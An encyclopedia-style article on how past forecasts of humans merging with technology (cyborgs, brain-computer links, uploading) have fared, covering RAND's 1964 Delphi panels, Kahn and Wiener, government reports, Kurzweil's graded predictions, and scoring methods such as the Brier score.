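# Track record of past forecasts that humans would fuse with their technology

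## What it means to fuse with technology, and how a forecast of it can be scored

Human-machine merging is the idea that people will join with their technology through devices in the body, copies of their minds that run on computers, or working partnerships so close that person and machine think as a unit. Scientists, expert panels, futurists and company founders have forecast it since about 1960, often giving a year. Many of those years have passed, so it should be possible to compare what each forecaster expected with what happened.

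Forecasts that humans will merge with technology are hard to score because "merge" has no fixed meaning. Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, wrote in *The Merge* (2017) that most guesses in Silicon Valley put the merge somewhere between 2025 and 2075. Altman thought it had begun a few years earlier, since phones and social media feeds already steered what people did and felt. It might continue with electrodes in the brain, Altman added, or "we could all just become really close friends with a chatbot". A critic in Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objected that some people do have intimate relationships with an AI, yet have not merged with it. On this point the two disagree about what the word means, not about any fact. Until the word is defined, the forecast can be read as either already true or decades off.

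### Where the words came from

"Cyborg" is the best known of the older terms, but it first meant something different. In *Cyborgs and Space*, Clynes and Kline (1960) were writing about astronauts. The human body unconsciously keeps its temperature, blood pressure and chemistry at levels suited to life on Earth. Clynes and Kline proposed changing those levels instead of carrying a bubble of Earth's air into space. In one of their examples, a sensor reads the astronaut's blood pressure, and a controller compares it with a value suited to space and releases a drug according to the difference. One component, a pump small enough to sit under a rat's skin, already existed and could release as little as a hundredth of a millilitre a day for 200 days.

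They coined "cyborg" for a body extended in this way, and they insisted that the added parts work unconsciously. An astronaut who must keep checking the life support "becomes a slave to the machine", whereas a cyborg's devices run without attention and leave it free to explore and think. The article contains no intelligent machine, so it is a mistake to cite the 1960 coinage as an early forecast that people would merge with AI. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider did write that year about thinking jointly with computers, which he called "man-computer symbiosis" and which required no surgery. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Cyborgs*, David Rorvik later popularised a looser sense of "cyborg", a "melding" of human and machine, in his nonfiction book *As Man Becomes Machine* (1971).

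### Four claims and a test for each

Forecasts that humans will merge with technology make at least four different claims, and each needs a test that someone else could apply without knowing what the forecaster had in mind.

Human-computer partnership is close joint work between a person and a computer, with no device in the body. One test is to compare how well the person alone, the computer alone, and the pair do the same task. The pair counts as a partnership if it does better than either alone. If the computer does just as well by itself, the person adds nothing to the result. This is a better test than whether people use computers, which everyone with a phone would pass.

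A restorative implant gives back a lost function such as hearing, movement or speech. The test is to measure that function in the same patient without the device and then with it. The claim holds if the function clearly improves towards the ordinary range, even if it doesn't reach it.

Many such implants are brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that read signals from the brain and turn them into commands or words, or that write signals into the brain. Official definitions of BCIs differ enough to change whether a forecast is judged correct. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), an international standard for the field's vocabulary, counts any direct link between the central nervous system and an outside system, in one direction or both, including headsets that rest on the scalp. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2021 covers only implants that restore lost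 movement or sensation to people with paralysis or amputation. A forecast that BCIs would be common by 2020 might therefore be correct only if gaming headbands count.

An enhancement implant gives someone with no medical need for it an ability beyond the range of healthy people who lack one. UNESCO, whose 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025, uses a broader standard, describing capacities raised "beyond what is therapeutically necessary". By that standard, an implant that gave a healthy but forgetful person an average memory would be an enhancement. The stricter definition excludes it and is closer to what enthusiasts have usually promised.

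A paralysed person with a BCI can move a cursor by intention alone, which no healthy person can do. It is hard to say whether this counts as enhancement, but it seems better to compare functions than mechanisms. The function is pointing at things on a screen, so the fair comparison is with a healthy person using a mouse. Even a patient who outperformed that person would meet only one of the two conditions.

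Whole brain emulation, or uploading, means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) ranks levels of success. The lower levels are an inventory of the brain's parts, a complete scan, and a database that combines them, none of which the paper counts as an emulation. A connectome (a map of neurons and the connections between them) therefore does not count as an upload. An emulation of an individual ranks higher. Its activity resembles that of the original brain more than that of any other, and it keeps most of the person's memories and skills. The paper also describes a personalised Turing test, which an emulation passes if people who know the original person cannot tell which of the two is answering them.

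The scan and the behaviour both matter, because a chatbot trained on someone's letters might fool that person's friends without any brain scan. Sandberg and Bostrom would call this a simulation, which copies outward results, whereas an emulation copies the inner workings that produce them. They put whether the copy would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person, on separate levels, which they leave aside as too hard to test. A forecast of uploading can be scored without answering either question.

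### The cochlear implant

The cochlear implant shows why the claims have to be kept separate. A microphone picks up sound, a processor selects and arranges it, and a transmitter sends it to a receiver under the skin. Electrodes then stimulate the auditory nerve directly, bypassing the damaged part of the ear. American regulators first approved the device for adults in the mid-1980s, and surgeons had implanted about 736,900 worldwide by December 2019, according to the US National Institute on Deafness and Other Communication Disorders (NIDCD).

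The cochlear implant works as a way to restore hearing. *Updated Guidelines for Best Practice in the Audiological Management of Adults* cites a 2020 review in which average word recognition rose from 8.2 percent with hearing aids to 53.9 percent with the implant. Among adults who had lost their hearing after learning to speak, 82 percent gained at least 15 percentage points in the implanted ear.

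The cochlear implant provides almost no evidence about enhancement. The recipients were deaf or severely hard of hearing, and NIDCD states that the implant "does not restore normal hearing". Its best results are in eligible children who receive one before 18 months of age, who can develop language at a rate comparable to hearing children, which is still within the ordinary human range. A forecaster who wrote in 1975 that implants would let deaf people follow speech by 2000 would have been right, but none of these operations would have supported a forecast that healthy people would by then be buying implants for sharper hearing.

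The device may not count as a BCI, since its electrodes touch a nerve and not the brain. Including or excluding it can change a count of "people with brain implants" by hundreds of thousands.

### What a scorable forecast contains

To make a forecast checkable, a forecaster has to state what must happen, to how many people, by when, and who will judge. Forecasters tend to leave out at least one of these. Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed old forecasts in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy. One forecast, from 1964, was that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. "Wide access" could mean thousands, millions or billions of users, and the growth of the internet makes the forecast true in different decades depending on which is meant. A single measurement can settle a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide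 would reach 380 parts per million by 2000.

The number of people matters just as much in forecasts of merging. One volunteer's operation is enough to fulfil a forecast that "the first person will" merge, but falls far short of "people will routinely" or "humanity will". Where a forecaster gave no number, it is fair to score the forecast under each reasonable reading. If every reading gives the same result, the vagueness doesn't affect the score.

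The score can also depend on who does the judging. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, the first of two such exercises, the researcher Stuart Armstrong organised volunteers to grade the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions. One group gave a rating of true or weakly true in 42 percent of its assessments and a second group in 30 percent, though both were judging against the same facts. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recommends naming an authoritative public source in advance, working through the edge cases, and saying what happens if the source stops publishing. Old forecasts of merging rarely include any of this, so a later judge has to supply it, and should apply the same rules to sceptics and enthusiasts.

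Four verdicts are then available:

- A *hit* is a forecast whose event had happened, on the scale stated, by the date stated.
- A *miss* is one whose date has passed without the event.
- A forecast is *open* while its date still lies ahead.
- It is *unscorable* if reasonable readings give different verdicts, or if it has no date or no checkable event.

Altman's 2025 remark that "the merge happens slowly", which TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes, cannot be scored. The same is true of Clynes and Kline's suggestion that astronauts might give up breathing in the "not too distant future", and of a sceptic's claim that machines will never *really* join with minds.

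### Probabilities, calibration and the Brier score

Counting hits and misses is a crude way to judge a forecaster who was unsure. As Muehlhauser points out, someone who is right half the time has done badly if they gave every forecast 90 percent confidence, but perfectly well if they gave each one 50 percent. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls things 70 percent likely, about 70 percent of them come true.

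The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability given to each event, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. For example, a forecaster in 1980 might have given a 90 percent chance that deaf people would be using implants to follow speech by 2000, and the same chance that a million healthy people would carry enhancement implants by 2020. Only the first happened, so the differences are 0.1 and 0.9, their squares are 0.01 and 0.81, and the score is 0.41. Answering "50 percent" to both questions would have scored 0.25, so this forecaster did worse than someone who claimed to know nothing. A forecaster who said 90 percent and 20 percent would have scored 0.025.

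The squaring has a purpose. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that weather forecasters could not improve by "playing the system". Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is p and announces q. The expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on the announcement, and it vanishes when q equals p, so honesty is the best policy. Somebody who believes 60 percent and announces certainty should expect 0.40 instead of 0.24. (Brier's own formula also counts the gap for "no rain", which doubles every figure.)

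Brier also noted that a forecaster with no skill does best by stating the long-run frequency of rain. In other fields, that frequency has to come from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to provide a starting estimate. The class is obvious for rain, but for an enhancement implant it could be earlier medical implants, consumer gadgets, or the same company's past promises, and each would give a different estimate.

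Checking calibration also requires many forecasts. Brier could use 85 rain forecasts, each covering six hours, but a forecast about merging with technology may take thirty years to yield one result. Few such forecasts include a probability. Expert panels more often give a median date, the year by which half of the respondents put the event's chance at 50 percent or more. This is roughly a 50 percent forecast, which scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens by then. One missed median date is therefore weak evidence against a panel, but a long list of misses is stronger evidence, because about half of the events should have happened on time.

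### Late, false and not yet due

A forecast is a miss if the event happens after the predicted date. In the second grading exercise, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, volunteers were instructed to count a prediction as true only if it was true in 2019, and to ignore the effects of COVID-19. Under the same instructions, a prediction of a major pandemic in 2018 would be false or weakly false, but a prediction of one "around 2018" would pass, which suggests a couple of years' grace only when the date included "around".

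Still, a late forecast and a false one call for different corrections. If the event happened late, the forecaster was right about what was possible but misjudged the pace, and can correct the next forecast by allowing more time. The slippage ratio measures the delay as the actual time divided by the predicted time, so a device promised in ten years that took twenty-five has a ratio of 2.5. If the event was never going to happen, allowing more time doesn't help. Until an event happens, nobody can tell whether the forecast is late or false. A device promised in 2000 for 2010 and still missing in 2026 has a ratio of at least 2.6, or no ratio if it never arrives.

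A forecast that seems to have come true late also needs checking, because what happened may not be what was predicted. One reader of the instructions remarked that Kurzweil's forecasts of remote learning suffered from naming 2019 instead of 2020. Another replied that Kurzweil had described remote learning as the normal state of affairs, whereas in the pandemic it was a temporary emergency measure.

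A fair hit rate, the share of a set of forecasts that came true by their dates, includes only forecasts whose dates have passed, even if some of the others have already been settled. A forecast that something will happen "by 2045" can come true early but cannot fail until 2045 is over. If two of ten such forecasts come true by 2026, counting those two and setting aside the rest as open gives a perfect record, even though the other eight could still fail. Counting early results would also be unfair to sceptics, because a forecast of "not before 2045" can fail at any time but cannot succeed until 2045.

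## Forecasts by expert panels and institutes

In 1963 the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute, started asking experts what would happen over the next fifty years. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) gives their answers, which include dates, now past, for a direct link between the human brain and a computer.

### How the 1964 study worked

Gordon and Helmer used the Delphi method, which surveys experts anonymously in several rounds and shows them the panel's earlier answers in each round after the first. They argued that people around a table follow the most persuasive speaker or the apparent majority, and dislike giving up an opinion they have voiced in public. Delphi respondents never meet, so they can change their minds without anyone noticing.

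About 150 people received invitations, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 35 worked at RAND and seven were RAND consultants. The outsiders included the writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke and the physicist Dennis Gabor. Engineers made up the largest group (20), followed by physical scientists (17) and mathematicians and logicians (14). The breakdown by profession has no category for doctors or biologists, even though the study forecast when artificial organs and changes to the brain would arrive.

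There were six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each received four questionnaires about two months apart, and on average 14 or 15 people replied each time. For the science panel the rounds went like this:

1. Respondents listed inventions that they thought the world urgently needed and could have within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer boiled the replies down to 49 items.
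2. For every item, respondents divided 100 percentage points among a series of periods, the last two being "later than 2013" and "never". From each reply Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which that person gave the item an even chance. They then took the median of those years and the quartiles. A quarter of the respondents gave a year earlier than the lower quartile, and a quarter gave one later than the upper quartile.
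3. On ten items the panel already agreed fairly well, so Gordon and Helmer announced the consensus and invited objections. They chose 17 of the other 39 for more questions, rewording some of them, and asked people with unusually early or late dates to explain themselves.
4. The panel saw the majority's view beside the dissenters' reasons and gave its final dates.

The dates could move a long way between rounds. The panel's median date for the wide use of drugs to change people's personalities was 2050 in the second round, 2000 in the third and 1983 in the fourth. Gordon and Helmer had sharpened the wording along the way, and the people answering had changed too, so the shift is not clear evidence that the respondents had persuaded each other. Of everyone who took part in the science panel, 47 percent filled in only one of the four questionnaires. Gordon and Helmer admitted that they could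 only guess why the medians had shifted.

When the science, automation, space and weapons panels answered a question more than once, their opinions converged, and the gap between the quartiles typically shrank to five-eighths of its original size. This agreement doesn't show that the forecasts were accurate, and part of it came from asking clearer questions. An early item for the automation panel was that computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth. Gordon and Helmer replaced this with a machine that could comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150. When they added that "comprehend" meant only answering the printed questions, the interquartile range narrowed from 1985–2025 to 1984–2000.

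### Two dates for joining brain and computer

RAND's science and automation panels both forecast dates for "man-machine symbiosis", in which a person would gain intelligence "by direct electromechanical interaction between his brain and a computing machine". In this report's terms, that is an enhancement implant. Licklider had used nearly the same phrase four years earlier for a partnership without surgery. The science panel also forecast a date for education by recording information directly on the brain.

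| Item | Panel | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-computer link that extends intelligence | Science | 1990 | 2020 | Never |
| Brain-computer link that extends intelligence | Automation | 1985 | 2010 | 2600 |
| Recording information directly on the brain | Science | 1997 | 2600 | Never |

(A later table gives the automation panel 2020 as well. This is a mistake: the 1964 report prints 2010 in two separate places.)

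By December 2026, a small number of people with paralysis had used implants to move cursors and produce words, but those devices restore a lost function. No implant had made anyone more intelligent, so both panels' median dates for the link were too early. The automation panel's median date was 46 years ahead and 62 years have passed, so its slippage ratio is at least 1.3. The science panel's ratio is at least 1.1.

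These are mild failures, given the spread of answers. At least a quarter of the science panel answered "never", meaning they thought the chance of the link would not reach 50% in any year. A quarter of the automation panel gave dates after 2600. Someone who had read all the answers in 1964, not just the medians, would have had no reason to be surprised that no such link exists in 2026.

But the wide spread doesn't entirely excuse the panels. The quartiles measure how much the respondents disagreed with each other, not how unsure each of them was. A quarter of the science panel expected even odds before 1990, and they were wrong by decades. And if the upper quartile is "never", the panel has hardly committed itself on that side, because no delay, however long, can fall outside the range.

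The panels disagreed unusually widely, even for this study. Gordon and Helmer found that the gap between the quartiles was, on average, about as long as the time from the survey to the median date, and that the median fell about a third of the way from the lower quartile to the upper. For an event with a median x years off, the quartiles would then fall at about ⅔x and 1⅔x years. The science panel's median of 2020 would put its quartiles at 2001 and 2057, but they were actually 1990 and never. The automation panel's quartiles would be 1995 and 2041, but they were actually 1985 and 2600. Gordon and Helmer cited the brain-computer link as an example of a question on which several rounds had failed to produce agreement.

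Three of the panels also gave dates by which they were 90 percent confident an event would happen. For events the panels expected by 2000, the 90 percent date was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50 percent date. If the same ratio held for the brain-computer link, the automation panel's 90 percent date would have been about 2047 and the science panel's about 2065. These estimates extend the ratio beyond the events it came from, but they give some idea of how much time the respondents might have wanted before anyone judged their forecasts wrong.

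Gordon and Helmer were also cautious about the link. Their sketches of the world in 1984 and 2000 omit it, and their sketch of 2100 includes it only as "a distinct possibility", in a chapter they did not present as a consensus. They listed the idea among those that had surprised them. The science panel gave the same median date, 2020, for the breeding of apes and dolphins for low-grade labour.

The item's wording affects its score more than any of this. In an earlier questionnaire, the automation panel's version described a person and a computer joined by electrical pick-offs from the brain and did not mention greater intelligence. That is roughly a modern brain-computer interface, which researchers had built for a few paralysed volunteers before 2010. Between rounds, the item changed from a device that reads signals to one that makes people more intelligent, and only the weaker, earlier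 version has been achieved.

The forecast about recording information on the brain will stay open for a very long time. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, RAND's own look back at the study, reported that Pentagon researchers had implanted information in the brains of mice. That result doesn't settle the forecast, because the panel was estimating when this would become a method of education.

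### Artificial organs by 1984

According to the sketch of 1984, transplants of natural organs and implants of artificial ones, made of plastic and electronic parts, "will be common practice" by then. Bauman counts artificial organs among the predictions that came true, since they keep people alive today, but the forecast was for 1984.

This forecast is unscorable, because whether it had come true by 1984 depends on what counts as an organ, and two readings are reasonable. If pacemakers and artificial heart valves count, the forecast is a hit, since surgeons were routinely fitting both by then. It was an easy forecast on that reading, because a questionnaire sent to the science panel had noted that plastic tubes, heart valves and electronic pacemakers were already in use. The same questionnaire treated whole organs as something still to come. If only whole organs count, the forecast is a miss,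 because the first patient received a permanent artificial heart only in December 1982, and the operation was not common two years later.

Gordon and Helmer conceded in their own critique of the study that perhaps a majority of the questions were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for the date of an event that could only happen gradually. The spread of artificial organs is an example. They also thought that the best-informed answers had been diluted, because each panel's questions covered far more than any one member knew well.

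The same sketch of 1984 also includes a permanent Moon base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus. Replacing body parts was among the more sensible expectations of the time.

### Kahn and Wiener's two lists

Three years after the RAND study, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation Kahn had co-founded, published *The Year 2000* (1967). The book listed 100 technical innovations as "very likely" in the last third of the century and another 25 as "less likely but important", without using the RAND study's rounds or medians.

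Three of the hundred items concern humans merging with technology. Item 14 was the extensive use of "cyborg" techniques, by which Kahn and Wiener meant mechanical aids or substitutes for organs, senses and limbs. Item 34 was the practical use of electronics to communicate directly with the brain and stimulate it. Item 63 was the use of mechanical and chemical means to improve people's analytical ability. Their shorter list included direct input into human memory and raising mental capacity by connecting the brain to a computer.

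| Forecast for 2000 | List | Position in 2000 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborg techniques (14) | Very likely | Pacemakers, artificial joints and cochlear implants in regular use | Hit |
| Electronic communication with the brain (34) | Very likely | Brain stimulators treated tremor; communication was experimental | Unscorable |
| Better analytical ability (63) | Very likely | Stimulant drugs and personal computers, but no implant | Unscorable |
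| Direct input into memory | Less likely | Nothing of the kind | Did not happen |
| Brain-computer augmentation | Less likely | Nothing of the kind | Did not happen |

Item 14, the only one limited to restorative devices, clearly came true. Item 34 covers both stimulating the brain and sending messages out of it, and a judge could fairly pass it or fail it. By 2000, doctors were using electrodes deep in the brain to control tremor, a practical form of stimulation, but only a few experimental patients had sent messages out through an implant. Item 63 is harder to judge. If a spreadsheet counts as a mechanical means of improving analysis, the forecast came true for anyone with an office job. If the improvement has to be in the person and remain when the computer is off, there were only drugs with modest effects, and nobody had an implant for this purpose.

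The two items on the shorter list are harder to score, because Kahn and Wiener described the 25 items on it as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five", not as things that would happen. That means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or a probability between about 17 and 83 percent. If an event does not occur, a forecast of 17 percent earns an excellent Brier score of 0.03, while a forecast of 83 percent earns a terrible 0.69. It is therefore impossible to say whether Kahn and Wiener did well or badly on either item. They were right, however, to rate replacement parts for the body as more likely than a computer that adds to the mind, since only the replacement parts existed by 2000.

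### What the judges made of the hundred

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight judges independently grade every forecast in the "very likely" list on a five-point scale. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, gives the full scale: 1 ("Bingo") for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 ("Okay") for a good prediction that had come true, 3 for "Not Yet", 4 for "Oops", and 5 for "What were they thinking?" About 45 percent of the forecasts passed, meaning that their average grade was 2 or lower.

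That pass mark is stricter than it looks, because a forecast can fail even when seven of the eight judges think it came true. If seven give it a 2 and one gives it a 3, the average is 2.125 and it fails. It would pass only if one of the seven had given it a "Bingo" instead. Muehlhauser notes that averaging grades of this kind is technically improper, but doubts that another method would change the overall picture. A separate assessment by Hines, who teaches forecasting at the University of Houston, gives this view some support. Working alone, Hines judged that 49 percent of the same 100 forecasts had clearly occurred by the turn of the century. Hines rated another 25 percent as close but did not count them as having occurred. The test was not blind, since Hines had just reread Albright's article.

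The judges rated none of the three forecasts about merging among the top four or the bottom four. The top four concern cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasting and lasers. Two of the bottom four concern changing how the body works through human hibernation, for hours or days in one case and for months or years in the other.

Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80 percent of those in computers and communication were correct, while no other field, including "Health and Humans", did better than about 50 percent. Albright thought this was because computing had been getting cheaper and more capable at a steady rate, a trend already visible in 1967. Lower costs let more people experiment, which kept the trend going.

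A brain implant is only partly a computing device. The chip, the radio link and the software that interprets the signals are computing, and a forecaster can extrapolate their progress with some confidence. The surgery, the reaction of living tissue to an electrode and the question of what the signals mean fall outside computing. A forecaster who applies the trend in computing to the whole device is likely to predict it too early, because the device can't be ready before its slowest-developing part.

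### Were Kahn and Wiener overconfident?

Whether 45 percent is a poor result depends on how sure Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that for each of the hundred one could find "a responsible opinion" that it was very likely by 2000, and that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to come true. If so, they were extremely overconfident, considerably more so than untrained people usually are on general knowledge questions.

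A forecaster who gave every forecast a 90 percent chance, when 45 percent came true, would have a Brier score of 0.45, where lower is better. The hits contribute 0.45 × 0.1², or 0.0045, and the failures contribute 0.55 × 0.9², or 0.4455. Saying 45 percent every time would have scored 0.45 × 0.55² + 0.55 × 0.45², or about 0.25. Nobody could have known in 1967 that 45 percent was the right number, but saying 50 percent every time would also have scored 0.25.

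Muehlhauser concedes that the sentence can be read another way. Many of the forecasts were so radical that it is hard to imagine two intelligent people expecting nearly all of them. Perhaps Kahn and Wiener agreed only that 90 to 95 of the hundred had "a great likelihood", by which they might have meant anything from 65 to 90 percent. They also denied that the book was an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, which makes it unclear whether they were forecasting at all. Many items are vague, and no one polled other experts in 1967 on which ones seemed obvious, so the 45 percent figure could have come from either safe or daring forecasts.

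Muehlhauser nevertheless judges Kahn and Wiener extremely overconfident, because of the shorter list. If the "less likely" items went up to 83 percent, the "very likely" ones must have started above that. The inference is valid but relies heavily on a loose phrase. Something with an 83 percent chance is hardly "substantially less likely" than anything, so Kahn and Wiener may not have meant "a factor of five" to apply in full at the top end. They may only have meant that they were very unsure about those 25 items.

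The forecasters were too confident on any natural meaning of "very likely", though the size of their error is uncertain. If they gave every item on the long list 83 percent, their score is 0.39. If they gave every item only 65 percent, it is 0.29, which is still worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every item 50 percent.

The RAND panels gave late dates for a brain-computer link and disagreed openly, which made their forecasts hard to fault but not much use for planning. Kahn and Wiener instead gave a list of forecasts for a specific year, so readers can measure how wrong they were.

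### Two government forecasts

Official bodies returned to the subject after 2000. An American workshop on "converging technologies", meaning nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science, led to a report in 2002. Its editors, Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge, listed fast, broadband interfaces between brains and machines among the visions they thought achievable within twenty years. They expected these interfaces to transform factory work and the control of cars, among other things, but the interfaces had done neither by 2022.

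The editors made this forecast conditional on society making the correct decisions and investments. They specified neither a sum of money nor a list of decisions, so nobody can check whether the condition was met, and anyone defending the forecast can say that it wasn't. The forecast therefore can't be scored as written. If the condition is ignored, the forecast was wrong, since factory workers do not run their machines by thought.

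A 2007 UK Ministry of Defence survey of strategic trends over the following three decades suggested that by 2035 developers could produce an information chip wired directly to the user's brain. The forecast has nine years to run, but its wording will make it hard to judge. "Could" is compatible with the chip never appearing. A generous judge might also count an implant that lets a paralysed patient look something up on the internet, although the ministry seems to have had in mind ordinary users choosing information and entertainment by thought. The fairest test is probably whether, by the end of 2035, a person with no medical need for an implant can get one and use it to obtain information. One such person would be enough, because the ministry wrote about developing the chip and not about how many people would have it.

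## Dated predictions by individual futurists

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts are the best test of how well an individual can predict humans merging with technology, because he made many, gave them dates, and other people have graded them. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Many of its claims concern computers that people would wear, have implanted, or view on displays at the eye.

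Kurzweil based his dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, argued that the price and capacity of information technologies improve exponentially because engineers use each generation of tools to build the next. When one approach reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did in the 1950s, another replaces it and the exponential improvement continues. He did not expect the number of blades on a razor to keep doubling, although it had gone from one to two to four, because a razor is not an information technology. He thought medicine had become an information technology now that scientists could read the genome and design treatments on computers, and his forecasts about human bodies depend heavily on that claim.

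### Grading the predictions for 2009

Armstrong split Kurzweil's account of 2009 into 172 statements. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that nine volunteers each received the statements in a different random order and graded between 10 and 172 of them on a five-point scale from true to false. This produced 531 grades, or about three per statement. Armstrong gave the predictions two extra years, until 2011, to come true. Volunteers had to interpret words like "routinely" as a reader in 1999 would have, give ambiguous statements no benefit of the doubt, and not mark statements down for being trivial.

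In the first group, 42 percent of grades were on the true side and 46 percent on the false side. The second group, who volunteered through the site Youtopia and could choose which statements to grade, put 30 percent on the true side and 57 percent on the false side. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment", and that even 30 percent was much better than chance.

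Nobody knows what hit rate chance alone would produce for these predictions. Several readers pointed out that a forecaster can raise a hit rate by adding safe predictions to bold ones. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel by 2009, and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first prediction false and the second true. Counted separately, they give Kurzweil a 50 percent hit rate on roads, even though an investor in intelligent roads who relied on the forecast would have lost money.

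### How Kurzweil reached 86 percent

Kurzweil's own count of correct predictions for 2009 is far higher. Of 147 predictions, he judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and three wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86 percent.

The total of 147 depends on how predictions are counted. Earlier in 2010 Kurzweil had counted 108 in the same book and judged 102 of them (94.4 percent) correct or essentially correct, according to John Rennie's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* in IEEE Spectrum. Armstrong counted 172. A paragraph of linked claims can count as one prediction or as five, which changes the hit rate. One reader, who required every part of a prediction to be right, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 10 to 20 percent on a sample where Armstrong had found at least half the predictions partly true. The same reader expected that grading each sentence separately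 would give a higher figure.

Kurzweil counts a prediction as "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a year or two of its deadline. He defends this by arguing that his book gave dates by decade, and that critics had said the events were decades or centuries away, not a few years late. He has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a computer from a person in conversation. If one first passes in 2033, Kapor wins the money, but Kurzweil asks whose vision of the future was correct.

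Kurzweil has a point that if something predicted for 2029 happened in 2033, the prediction would be less wrong than a sceptic's "never". But this defence is awkward for Kurzweil, who took up forecasting after noticing that most inventions fail because of bad timing. IEEE Spectrum similarly objected that the timing would matter to anyone who had relied on his dates to bring a product to market.

Predictions that came true late explain little of the gap. Without them, Kurzweil's figure is still 78 percent, and Armstrong's volunteers allowed a delay of two years. Their 42 percent includes statements graded only weakly true, and Kurzweil's comparable figure would be 98 percent if his partially correct predictions were also counted. Most of the disagreement must come from how the judges interpreted the predictions and what they believed about the world in 2009.

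Kurzweil's prediction about computers on the body can be read in very different ways. He wrote that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, joined in a "body LAN" (local area network). He later judged this essentially correct by picturing someone at a desk and counting the phone, camera, music player and headset in the person's pockets, along with the desktop computer and the printer. He said this came "close to a dozen" and that processors with several cores would soon push the number higher, since he counted each core as a computer. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* objected that nobody in the 1990s used the word "computer" that way.

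Kurzweil also predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He marked this prediction correct, citing an estimate that 500 million processors had gone into wearable products in 2009. Some of the examples fit the prediction, such as running shoes with a microprocessor in the sole, but others don't, such as a travel jacket with 18 pockets for carrying separate gadgets.

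Kurzweil also defended his prediction of displays that project images directly onto the eyes. He argued that some army units used them, that Japanese companies were making more, and that he had not predicted they would be common. Read that way, the prediction is true, but it forecast nothing new, because pilots were already using head-mounted displays in 1999.

Rennie found the same problem in a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil predicted that "by 2010 computers will disappear" into clothing and surroundings, with images written directly to the retina. Taken literally, this was false. If he meant only that phones and other small devices would take over some of a computer's work, he was describing products that had been on sale since 2002, such as BlackBerry and Treo smartphones. A judge can use either reading, but shouldn't credit a forecaster with a bold prediction when only the milder one was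 accurate.

Kurzweil's best reply to critics is that they choose their examples. Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil responds to Newsweek* quotes the complaint that the magazine listed three accurate predictions and a larger number of "false" ones, some of which were true. When a Forbes writer called the predictions for 2009 "mostly inaccurate", Kurzweil answered in *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012) that this description was inaccurate and pointed to the full set of 147. The objection also applies to Rennie's article, which has too few examples to establish a hit rate, but not to Armstrong's exercise, in which volunteers worked through all the statements in random order.

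### A stricter count

The software engineer Dan Luu reviewed the futurists on a Wikipedia list and gave Kurzweil a hit rate of 7 percent. Of the 59 predictions that could be rated, Luu judged 4 correct, or 7 of 62 with some doubtful ones included. Luu took them from Wikipedia's bulleted summary of Kurzweil's dated predictions. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited the same summary in support of the 86 percent figure.

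Luu's sample, unlike Kurzweil's, draws on more than one book and runs from 1985 to 2019. Luu also counted any prediction that was only partly true as a failure. One prediction was that by 2009 people would be using computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. It failed because Luu accepted only the book-sized computers. A less specific prediction that mentioned only those would have passed. The rule is fair to someone who relied on the whole prediction, but it is a poor measure of how close the forecaster came.

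Luu found that the predictions Kurzweil got right tended to be safe, dull ones, such as that the world economy would avoid a general collapse and that deaf people would be using cochlear implants. Kurzweil's low hit rate would be forgivable if he had made only wild predictions and a few had come true, but Luu found that the wild ones failed.

Kurzweil's accuracy was not unusually low. Luu scored the physicist Michio Kaku at 3 percent and the business futurist Patrick Dixon at 10 percent, and found most of the others' predictions too vague or too far in the future to rate. People who wrote about their own field did better, and a software engineer's predictions about the computer industry reached 50 percent.

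### The predictions for 2019

For 2019 Armstrong cut Kurzweil's account into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers produced 3,078 assessments. The technology news site Slashdot gives the breakdown:

| Grade | Share of assessments |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

(The shares add up to 101 because of rounding.)

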